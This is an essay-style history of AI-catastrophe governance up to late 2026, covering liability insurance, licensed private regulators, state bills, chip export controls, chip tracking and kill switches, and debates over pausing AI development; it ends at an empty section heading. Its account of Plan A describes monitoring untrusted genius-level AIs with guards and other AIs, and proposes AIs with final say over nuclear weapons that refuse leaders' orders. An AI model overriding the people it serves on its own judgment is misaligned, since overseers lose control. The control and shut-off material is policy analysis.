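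The market in 2026 is far from any of this. As of March, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in older policies that do not mention AI, according to Trout and colleagues. Since January, American insurers have been able to use a standard clause that excludes generative AI from general liability policies, and several large insurers have written their own exclusions. A few specialists sell policies designed for AI, with limits of up to $50 million. The award in the example above would be about two hundred times that maximum. California and New York generally forbid insurers to cover punitive damages, so a developer there might have to pay most of the award from its own assets.

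Trout and colleagues worry that a disaster would make insurers withdraw suddenly, as they did from terrorism risk after September 11, 2001, when aircraft stayed grounded and building projects stopped until the government stepped in. They think policies worth billions are possible by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. Trout and two of the co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which maintains one of those standards, so they have an interest in the optimistic forecast.

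### Licensed private regulators

Liability leaves companies to work out for themselves how to be safe. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the law professor Gillian Hadfield wanted someone outside the company to check its safety, but doubted that governments had the skill. In December 2019 they released *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), which proposed that the government set the goals of regulation and private firms compete to meet them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these firms as its regulator.

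*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) applies the idea to biological weapons. The government would set a deadline for every developer of advanced models to contract with a licensed testing firm. A group of experts would license firms whose methods gave "high confidence" that terrorists could not use a model to make listed toxins. The firms would try to trick each model into giving dangerous help. To win customers, they would invent better ways to do this and compete on price and convenience, but a firm whose tests missed too much would lose its licence.

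The obvious danger is that a company will choose the most lenient regulator. Banks paid the credit-rating agencies that gave high ratings to bad investments before the 2008 financial crisis. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing certify much of its own work before two 737 MAX aircraft crashed. Hadfield and Clark blame both failures on weak government oversight. They argue that a government could more easily watch five or ten regulators than a thousand companies, and that the regulators would report each other's cheating.

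The proposal seems better suited to self-driving cars than to superintelligence. A government can count car accidents and see which regulator's customers have too many, but it can't compare regulators by how many catastrophes they allow. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and Hadfield and Clark also accept that competition between regulators may fail if only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI.

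### Bills in California and New York

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was the first major attempt to write a duty to prevent AI catastrophes into American law. It covered models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train, and some expensive modified versions of them. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from causes such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. They would also have needed a written safety plan, a way to shut the model down, and yearly outside audits.

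The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that broke these rules. In August, after Anthropic and others had asked for changes, legislators dropped a planned new agency and limited lawsuits filed before any harm had occurred. These changes moved the bill towards liability and away from supervision. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. His stated objection was, in effect, that the bill was too narrow. He said it regulated models by their size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and could give the public a false sense of security.

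A year later to the day, Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53, which is mainly about transparency. Companies that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report such dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. It omits SB 1047's general duty of care, so a company that publishes a weak plan and follows it has probably complied.

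New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people or doing $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless one of the federal attempts to override state AI laws succeeds.

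California's SB 813, from State Senator Jerry McNerney, came closest to a regulatory market. It would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence in lawsuits over injury or damage. Certification would have been voluntary, whereas Hadfield and Clark wanted to require companies to hire a regulator. Dean Ball, the classical liberal who opposes almost all AI regulation, had proposed a similar exchange of certification for legal protection in 2025. The legislature did not pass SB 813 that year.

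Offering developers legal protection in exchange for certification conflicts with Weil's plan. He told AXRP that it would be "a really bad outcome" if regulation displaced the right to sue. A certificate that protects a developer in court removes the developer's reason to do more than the certifier requires, and Trout and colleagues warn that a poor standard could get locked into law. Supporters of certification can answer that developers will not volunteer for inspection without something in return.

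### Conviction, caution or economics

Much of this resembles earlier Extropian ideas. In 1991 Tom Bell described a stateless society in which insurers enforced the law, and Hanson had suggested that private bodies could make law while a government policed them. Distrust of officials is clearest in a response to Hanson that is also called *Foom Liability*. Its author at first thought the proposal amounted to a near-total ban on advanced AI, but came to prefer it to any likely pause. The response calls for the most ambitious laboratories to carry $10 billion to $100 billion of insurance, and predicts that whoever had to pay the damages would study the risks more carefully than politicians or bureaucrats would.

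Most of the other proposals rest on economic arguments. Weil starts from externalities and the fact that developers know more than governments about making AI safe. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) disagreed with three other scholars who suggested that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until regulators were ready. He put liability first but did not reject regulation, and he told AXRP that some direct rules might also be worth having. By 2026 he wanted the required insurance to increase with a model's dangerous abilities, according to a Harvard College (2026) notice for one of his talks. Trout counts it as an advantage that insurers might lobby for stricter regulation, which libertarians generally oppose.

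Hadfield and Clark are even further from the Extropians. They think governments are too slow and have too little expertise to regulate AI alone, but they also object to letting companies and private standards bodies make choices that belong to voters.

Political caution explains the laws better than it explains the proposals. In both states, legislators first proposed a duty to prevent catastrophe, but the governor signed something closer to a duty to disclose. None of these laws requires developers to carry insurance, although Hanson, the most libertarian of the main proponents, would make it compulsory.

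## Chip export controls and chip tracking, 2022–2026

In October 2022, before California or New York had passed any law about AI catastrophes, the US government began limiting which AI chips companies could sell to China. It did so mainly to keep a military and economic rival behind. Many people who want AI development to slow down or stop have supported these rules anyway, because enforcing a limit on AI would require many of the same controls.

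### Why governments chose chips

An AI developer needs skilled people, data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms can spread as PGP did. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, explains why compute is easier to govern. Large data centres use so much electricity that outsiders can detect them. Sellers can withhold chips from a buyer, which nobody can do with a published idea. Officials can count chips and rate their speed, and only a few companies design and make the best ones. Chips are also harder to smuggle because servers are heavy.

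The same paper warned that badly aimed controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power. It advised governments to leave small-scale computing alone.

### The export rules

The rules of October 7, 2022 required a licence to send China any chip that exceeded limits on both its processing speed and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Data exchange speed matters most in large training runs. Nvidia's A100 exceeded both limits. A month later the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, essentially the same chip with its data exchange speed cut from 600 gigabytes a second to 400.

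In October 2023 officials dropped the limit on data exchange. The main test became a score, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 does 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 15,824. The main threshold was 4,800, with lower ones for chips that fit a lot of performance into a small area. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. It scored 2,368, below the threshold of 2,400 for a chip of its density. The 2023 revision also extended the licence requirement to more than forty other countries, to stop buyers there from reselling chips to China.

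The Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, in its last week in office in January 2025. It would have let eighteen close allies buy chips with few restrictions and blocked almost all sales to countries under a US arms embargo, including China. It would have limited most other countries to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s each through 2027, though trusted companies could apply for more. It would also have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule, saying it would stifle innovation and offend friendly countries.

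The Trump administration changed its policy on chip sales to China several times. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 there, having called the chip a "loophole", according to CPO Magazine. It allowed the sales again in July after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for them, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of the revenue from them. In December President Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which scores almost seven times as high as the H20, if the government received 25% of the revenue.

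The conditions for those sales followed in January 2026, and Scott Alexander lists them in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Chipmakers have to check their customers' identities as banks do, and show that the customers check their own customers. They have to certify that the chips will be physically secure, and that nobody will disclose the weights of a model trained on the chips without telling the US government. An independent laboratory tests the chips to confirm they are no faster than the seller claims.

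A Chinese company could still avoid the controls by renting chips in another country. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a rule to prevent this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre now needs a licence for advanced chips if it provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

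### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, deals with chips after they leave the United States. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. The act's central provision, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The department could choose location signals or settle for "periodic" audits. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that an owner who knows when auditors are coming can move the evidence, and says that nuclear inspectors come at short notice for this reason.

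The bill gained support in November after news reports alleged that Huang had been having an affair with a technology executive whom US officials believe to be a Chinese spy. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a consensus was growing in Congress to limit chip exports to China (The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). On December 3, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that leaders needed to attach the Chip Security Act and two related bills to the annual defence bill, according to a report the next day (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

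One of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict the machines that make advanced chips and give allies 150 days to align their rules with it. Huang told senators that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

### Safety and rivalry with China

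CAIS Action Fund, the political arm of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, supports the Chip Security Act. The Center organised the 2023 statement on extinction, but the Fund's *The Chip Security Act* justifies the Act as a way to keep chips from foreign adversaries, a reason any opponent of China could accept. Anthropic publicly supported the diffusion rule in 2025 and asked for parts of it to be stricter. Dario Amodei has argued that export controls could keep the United States and its allies ahead of China in AI. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it also gains commercially from export controls.

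Most politicians who support these bills talk about China. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026), an American Enterprise Institute article, calls for closing loopholes so that the United States can "win the AI race", whereas people who believe superintelligence would kill everyone do not want anyone to win it.

There are still two safety arguments for the controls. A larger American lead might give American companies time to slow down if a model looked dangerous, though they would have to use the lead for that. A treaty would also need a reliable record of where the chips are. This second argument supports tracking much more than a sales ban, because a ban gives China a reason to make its own chips in factories that no foreigner inspects, which would make a later treaty harder to verify. Neither argument justifies letting American companies buy as many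 chips as they like, which all these rules allow.

### How a chip could prove where it is

A location check can rely on the speed of light. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside. If the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 750 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away. The weak point is the secret key, because someone who extracted it could answer from an ordinary computer in Singapore while the chip worked in Shenzhen.

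Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group, puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best. That is accurate enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China.

Until recently, people disagreed about whether companies could track chips on a large scale. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They did not put this in writing. But on November 30 Nvidia announced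 that it would require neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software. The software estimates location partly from communication delays and already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

Remote shut-off would go further. In one proposed design, a chip runs only while it holds a valid licence, which is a short message signed with a regulator's secret key. Each licence covers a fixed amount of computing, and the regulator stops the chip by not sending another. This works even if the owner disconnects the chip from the internet, because the old licence runs out. The designers could also make the chip require licences from two governments, so that either could stop it.

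### Nvidia and the Clipper chip

Nvidia objected to such mechanisms in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, which compared them to the Clipper chip, a 1990s telephone chip whose spare keys the government planned to hold. Nvidia argued that a built-in shut-off creates a single point of failure that a hostile country or criminal could use. It rejected the comparison with the "find my phone" feature because that feature is optional software that the user controls.

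Nvidia had a commercial reason to write this post. Chinese regulators had summoned its executives the week before to ask whether the H20 contained tracking, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, and the company published the post in Chinese as well as English. Fifteen months later, Nvidia was making its own tracking software compulsory for some customers, so "optional" no longer describes the software. The proposed legislation has also changed. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) described a bill that would have had officials assess ways to stop unauthorised use. The current text, as the CAIS Action Fund points out, rules out any reading that would require a kill switch.

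The comparison with Clipper therefore applies more to the shut-off in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the United States and China.

| | Encryption in the 1990s | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of another copy | Almost nothing for software | About $30,000 to $40,000 for an H100 |
| Who can make one | Any competent programmer | A few designers, most of them dependent on one manufacturer |
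| Who holds the key | Under Clipper, two US agencies with half each | Under Plan A, the US and Chinese governments, each able to act alone |
| Whom the system watches | Anyone whose calls the police record | Companies that own or rent many chips |

The encryption rules failed because people could easily copy software, which they can't do with chips. But they can copy a trained model, so a smuggled cluster only has to go unnoticed until it finishes one training run. The small number of chip manufacturers gives the government a more lasting advantage, at least until China can make competitive chips in quantity.

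The shut-off keys are less dangerous than Clipper's in one way and more dangerous in another. A stolen shut-off key would reveal nothing private, and everyone would notice when the data centres stopped, whereas a thief with Clipper's keys could have listened to calls unnoticed. But Plan A gives each government the full power to stop the chips, because neither trusts the other to act, while neither agency could have used its half of a Clipper key alone. Nvidia's warning about single points of failure is strongest here, because if hospitals and banks depend on AI by then, one stolen key or one reckless leader could do enormous damage.

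Nvidia, however, drew the wrong lesson from Clipper's best-known flaw. It wrote that Clipper's flaws could have let malicious people tamper with the system, but the one Matt Blaze found let a phone's owner keep the strong encryption while locking the police out. This suggests that an owner with physical access to an AI chip may find a way to disable the government's mechanism, which is a better reason to doubt that tracking will work than to fear hackers.

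Surveillance under chip rules mostly concerns companies, but honest companies bear some of the burden, as they did in the 1990s. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at a firm that supplies servers in Malaysia, complained that customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of rules. He thought extra safeguards were good for weeding out bad buyers, but he worried about "vilifying an entire region" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

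### Alexander's defence of Plan A

Several critics called Plan A's chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Alexander replied in July 2026 with *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which listed what the rules would require.

Chip factories, companies that buy AI chips and data centres that host them would all register with the government and submit to inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell their chips. Data centres would have to be very secure against cyberattack, and their chips would eventually contain cryptographic software that let either China or the United States halt them at any time. Until that technology was ready, cruder switches would be enough. Data centres that trained AI would also publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and be able to prove that they were running the code they claimed to run.

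Alexander compared this to the American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall, whose manufacturers and pharmacies also register and face inspections. The rules annoy doctors and patients, who fill out forms, miss prescriptions and sometimes face crippling shortages. But a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and the country has not become a police state. He thought chip factories would be easier to regulate than Xanax factories because there are fewer of them and bigger companies own them.

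The comparison works well for registration and inspection, but it leaves out the shut-off, since no foreign government can stop an American pharmacy from selling Xanax. It also understates how far the medicine rules reach. By Alexander's own account, pharmacies enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult, so the system tracks millions of patients as well as factories. The same kind of system failed to keep enormous numbers of opioid pills from reaching addicts, and a treaty on superintelligence could tolerate much less leakage.

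Alexander admitted three main drawbacks, which he called "substantial". The chip industry would go from typically regulated, at about the 50th percentile, to one of the most heavily regulated, at about the 95th. His own estimate was milder, from the 40th to the 75th, while a chip expert he consulted said the 20th to the 95th. Governments might have to tax consumer hardware for a time, and they would also end the training of new open-weight models. He guessed that chip prices would rise by a few per cent, which would hardly matter when the price of computing power falls by 30% a year.

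He also pointed out that the Trump administration had introduced the January 2026 rules, which he thought went a good part of the way towards those in Plan A, and that he knew of no protest from the plan's critics. His complaint about inconsistency is fair, but the January rules set conditions on selling chips to China, while Plan A would apply to American companies at home, where a libertarian has more reason to object.

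### Whether controls would reach ordinary computers

Landau-Taylor is among those who fear that controls will eventually reach home computers. Alexander answered that Plan A targets chips that cost about $40,000 each, so any device that costs less can't contain one. Linking small chips together works badly because they have little memory and communicate slowly. The largest successful training run spread over many locations has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and even that run used AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. Alexander thought that even the Chinese government could not assemble that many in secret.

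But the plan could eventually restrict consumer hardware. If production were on course to roughly double from its current level, which Alexander expects in the mid-2030s at present growth rates, governments might limit it with tradable permits, have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI, or both. Governments would not require licences for laptops or confiscate them, but a cypherpunk would still object to a home computer designed to block a program its owner had chosen to run.

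Such a redesign might not work either. In 2021 Nvidia halved the speed at which a new gaming card could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The company soon accidentally released a driver that removed the limit, and by 2022 miners had fully defeated the restriction on similar cards.

The 2023 export rules for AI chips also covered a consumer product. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card that launched at $1,599, was restricted because its performance score of about 5,300 exceeded the threshold of 4,800. Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China. The rules did not stop Americans from buying the card, but they show that a fixed performance limit can come to cover household goods within a few years, at a price far below Alexander's $40,000.

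Better algorithms also cast doubt on the 5–10% estimate. If they keep improving threefold a year, the rate MIRI's treaty drafters cite, then after four years about 0.1% of today's phones and computers would be enough to match a 2026 frontier model. Criminals have assembled networks of millions of hijacked machines before, though slow connections would still make it very hard to use one for this. Unlike a permanent freeze, Plan A partly addresses the problem by letting the permitted level of AI rise gradually, so a secret model as good as those of 2026 would be well behind the legal ones by 2030.

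## Disagreement among safety advocates over halting, slowing or building, 2023–2026

MIRI's draft treaty would stop AI development, while the AI Futures Project's Plan A would let it continue under a limit that rises gradually. Both groups think superintelligence could kill everyone, and both want the United States and China to control the supply of AI chips. Other people share their fear but expect less from governments. Some of them work at AI companies and hope the most careful company will stay ahead. Others think nobody who believes in the danger should work there.

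### The 2023 debate on a pause

In September 2023, six months after the pause letter, the Effective Altruism Forum published a series of essays for and against a pause. Scott Alexander, who summed up the debate, noted that nobody in it defended the simple six-month stop the letter had requested. Companies would hardly notice such a short pause and would then resume where they had left off.

The contributors asked for different things. Rob Bensinger of MIRI wanted to halt AI worldwide for as long as necessary. Some wanted a regulator to hold back each powerful model until its developer had shown it was safe. Others wanted to delay a pause until models were advanced enough for safety researchers to learn the most from them. Nora Belrose of EleutherAI thought a pause would probably backfire, because people learn to align AI by working with the strongest models, and because development would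 move to countries that cared less about safety.

Readers argued about whether tests for dangerous abilities could replace a pause. One pointed out that somebody still has to stop development when a model fails the test, and that getting companies and governments to agree could take years. Another, sceptical of most regulation, replied that test results could persuade a sceptic. Someone else suggested a cap on computing power that would rise each year, much like Plan A's limit. One reader complained that the essays ignored the First Amendment and Bernstein's lawsuit over encryption, which any cypherpunk would have brought up.

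### Plan A and its rivals

The AI Futures Project thinks companies will probably build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the agreement as an arms control deal that would let each country take its time without fearing that the other would cut corners.

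Alexander, who wrote a small part of the plan, explains the schedule in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). From the early 2030s the two governments would jointly raise the limit on AI's abilities and make the resulting models available worldwide. In the mid-2030s they would stop at systems about as capable as the greatest human geniuses. Guards and other AIs would watch these systems inside secure data centres, so that researchers could use them for alignment work without trusting them.

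Governments would give AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons around 2040, if researchers were very confident that the AIs were aligned. Human leaders would still decide ordinary policy, but an AI would refuse if a leader tried to launch missiles for no reason. This is close to Yudkowsky's Sysop, except that governments would create it after years of supervised testing. Other countries would get data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth, but Alexander calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

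The project compares Plan A with four alternatives:

- Plan B, "Fight China": the United States sabotages other countries' projects to gain time.
- Plan C, "Burn the Lead": whoever is ahead spends the lead on safety work.
- Plan D, "Race to ASI": developers keep racing to superintelligence.
- Plan S, "Shut It All Down": governments stop the development of more advanced AI.

The AI Futures Project expects the winner of a race to have only a small lead and not to give it up for safety. Even if a company did align its AI, a few people, or perhaps one, might control the world's only superintelligences for some months.

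According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the project is sympathetic to a shutdown but thinks that support would be hard to win and that the agreement would become unstable over time. Alexander gives several reasons to expect this instability. Past treaties have broken down: the American and Russian limits on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, and the United States left the Iran nuclear deal after about two years. The project also estimates that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and that a secret military programme using them might become decisive after a little over a decade. Meanwhile, better chips and methods would let ever smaller laboratories train dangerous systems.

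These are good reasons to plan for the end of a halt, but they don't show that a halt would collapse sooner than Plan A, which depends on the same two governments and much the same inspections. The project answers that people would have more to lose if Plan A collapsed than if a halt did. In the scenario, governments pay every citizen a dividend that grows from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Alexander calls this part of the story a "pleasant fantasy", and with ordinary economic growth there would be much less reason to keep the deal.

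Nate Soares of MIRI called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but doubted that it would work as written. He expected people who use AIs to study alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thought the right answer was probably that modern methods cannot safely produce superintelligence, and he doubted that people would accept this and back off. But he thought trying Plan A might at least produce the evidence that persuades leaders to switch to a shutdown, which he said "has a shot".

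Soares and the project disagree mostly about whether genius-level AIs can help solve alignment, and much less about how far to trust the state. A libertarian might still prefer Plan A, because a shutdown lasting generations would eventually have to cover ordinary computers. In a LessWrong discussion of the plan, one participant favoured a compromise in which governments would tightly restrict chip supply but not try to stop better algorithms. This might gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, with less policing of research.

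Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, is less attached to any one plan. He argues that some opponents of restraint admit humanity might need to slow AI to survive, yet offer no way to do it. In those cases, he writes, their position amounts to "our plan is to die". He wants governments at least to build "the brakes", so that they can slow AI if evidence of danger grows.

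Carlsmith also shares some of the critics' fears about an international agreement, which could concentrate power, centralize AI development or give authoritarian countries an advantage. He is more hopeful about domestic regulation, though still fairly pessimistic. His fear of authoritarian rivals matches one of the arguments his employer, Anthropic, makes for export controls, and the company would benefit from any policy that kept it ahead. But the measures he wants for slowing AI development would also restrain Anthropic, so self-interest only partly explains the essay.

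### Whether worried staff should resign

In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) considered what to do if no treaty comes. In his broader version of Plan C, the companies that take alignment seriously would pause together until careless rivals had almost caught up, study AIs on the brink of superintelligence during the pause, and then release a system they hoped was aligned. He called this dangerous but found it hard to think of anything better.

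Alexander criticized a position he named SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He described its supporters as believing that careful companies should stop even if others continue, that worried employees should quit even if they work on alignment, and that a country should restrict AI even if its rivals do not. He thought this would ruin the chances of Plan C and do little or nothing to bring a treaty closer.

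He also wrote that until about 2023, most people in AI safety thought a global pause was very unlikely and that they should prepare for a race. After ChatGPT alarmed the public, they decided a pause was more achievable than they had thought. By his account, they changed their forecast about politics rather than their view of the state. That fits MIRI's own explanation of its turn to policy, but it fits Yudkowsky's view in 2001 less well, since he thought even attempting a ban would do harm.

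In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the world should prepare for both outcomes. But he thought resignations help the campaign for a treaty and may not do Plan C much harm. He also argued that anyone who keeps building something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is the best recent evidence of what resignations can achieve. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, report that the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in the days that followed. Yglesias (2026), in *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I*, says the resignation became a huge national story after the Hugging Face break-in, so it might have achieved much less in a quieter month.

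Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, objected that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a company would announce that it had stopped research on more capable models, define the pause to suit its own teams, and move staff to alignment and products. If nobody followed, it would resume training and would lose only some of its lead. Irving also doubted that a conditional promise is easier to obtain than a pause, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing.

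### Buterin's charge against Alexander

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied to Alexander in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Buterin had considered Alexander one of his heroes since his teens, but thought Plan C was the exact opposite of what Alexander had taught in the 2010s.

Buterin relied most on Alexander's essay "Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons". In the passage he quotes, Alexander calls logical debate "an asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right, while violence and rhetoric work equally well for anyone. Buterin drew from this and similar essays the general rule that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way. He thought Plan C failed this test because any company or country can decide that it is the good one and must therefore get ahead. In practice, he thought, it amounted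 to the same plan as openly nationalistic calls to win the race.

Buterin blamed a shift among Bay Area AI intellectuals from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking. He expressed sympathy for laboratories in China and elsewhere that publish their models' weights. His distrust of a small group with decisive power is closer to the cypherpunks' views than anything in Plan C is.

Alexander's answer appears in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026). He repeated that his first choice was a mutual pause and his second was a pause among careful companies, but said he had never believed that people who fail to get a fair bargain should surrender. For example, he thinks war is evil but would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army.

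In a different comparison, Pace imagined drug cartels arming to overthrow Mexico's government and a group of citizens arming to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy later. Pace asked whether a government that stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

The comparisons differ over whether the careful side is itself dangerous. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but suppose a careless company's superintelligence has a 50% chance of killing everyone and a careful company's has a 30% chance. If the careful company stays in the race and wins half the time, the overall risk falls from 50% to 40%. But if its presence speeds up the race enough to add ten percentage points to both companies' risks, the overall risk is 50%, the same as if it had dropped out.

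Buterin is right that anyone can use Plan C's reasoning, but Alexander has not simply dropped his old principles, because liberals have usually allowed self-defence when bargaining fails. However, they have been much less willing to allow it when it endangers bystanders who never agreed to the risk, and Plan C would endanger everyone.

### Protest and the public

Some safety advocates prefer to pressure the companies from outside. Holly Elmore argued in the 2023 debate for taking the case to the public, and in February 2026 demonstrators in London marched from OpenAI's offices to those of Meta and Google DeepMind. Grace's *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) describes colleagues who are uneasy about this approach. They worry that regulation will be excessive and that AI development might never restart after a stop, and they treat the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god".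 Grace thinks all these risks are small compared with the risk of failing to stop dangerous AI soon.

The fear of a permanent stop sounds libertarian. Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that preventing technological progress has historically been "one of the worst possible bets", and that everyone who obstructs a technology thinks their own case is justified. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." Yet both support a treaty that would give governments more control over AI than over almost any other industry.

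Reliance on companies probably has causes other than libertarianism, which can hardly explain the attitude of most effective altruists, since few of them call themselves libertarians. Alexander treats relying on companies as a fallback in case governments fail, whereas a libertarian would normally try it first. Company employees have careers and shares to protect, and people who have spent years winning over those employees may not want a public campaign against them.

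Someone who learned from Alexander's old essay to value careful argument over rhetoric might dislike slogans and crowds whatever they thought of the state. This may explain distaste for protest better than libertarianism does, because marching and resigning are both voluntary. One reader of the 2023 debate hoped that a pause campaign would work mainly by making reckless AI development shameful, with or without a law. Max More had also preferred public pressure to global regulation.

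## Political alliances after the 2024 US election

While AI safety advocates argued about how much to ask of governments, several Silicon Valley investors were gaining influence over the US government. In July 2024 Elon Musk endorsed Donald Trump. A few days later Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests heavily in AI, said they would support Trump too. David Sacks, another investor, had already held a fundraiser for Trump in San Francisco. JD Vance, Trump's running mate, had worked for one of Peter Thiel's firms. These investors and founders became known as the tech right.

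Thiel, a former donor to Yudkowsky's institute, and Musk, who signed the 2023 pause letter, had once been on good terms with the safety movement. Andreessen and Sacks had not, so the alliance with Trump divided fewer former allies than one might infer from the later quarrels. Musk has also kept ties to both sides. Johnston reports that in September 2026 he joined Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI in supporting ways to pace the development of the most advanced AI.

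### The tech right in government

AI was only one reason for the endorsements. Andreessen and Horowitz also disliked President Biden's tax proposals and his treatment of cryptocurrency companies. But Republicans had promised in their platform to repeal Biden's October 2023 AI order, and Trump did so on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The order had required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the government and share the results of their safety tests. It did not require them to get permission to train a model, so the tech right's first victory was the repeal of a rule much weaker than the ones safety advocates wanted.

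In July 2025 Trump announced an AI Action Plan and signed three orders. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, an essay hostile to the industry, the orders cleared the way for data centres, promoted exports of American AI and tried to prevent "woke AI". A libertarian could welcome the data-centre order. The "woke AI" order is harder to reconcile with distrust of the state, because it used government purchasing to influence models' output about politics.

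In October 2025, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of using fear to win favourable regulation. He was replying to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, admitted to being afraid of what AI was becoming. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that the company agreed with much of the administration's AI policy and already worked for the Defense Department. One disagreement was over state laws, as Anthropic had supported California's SB 53 and opposed a plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years.

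### Overriding the states

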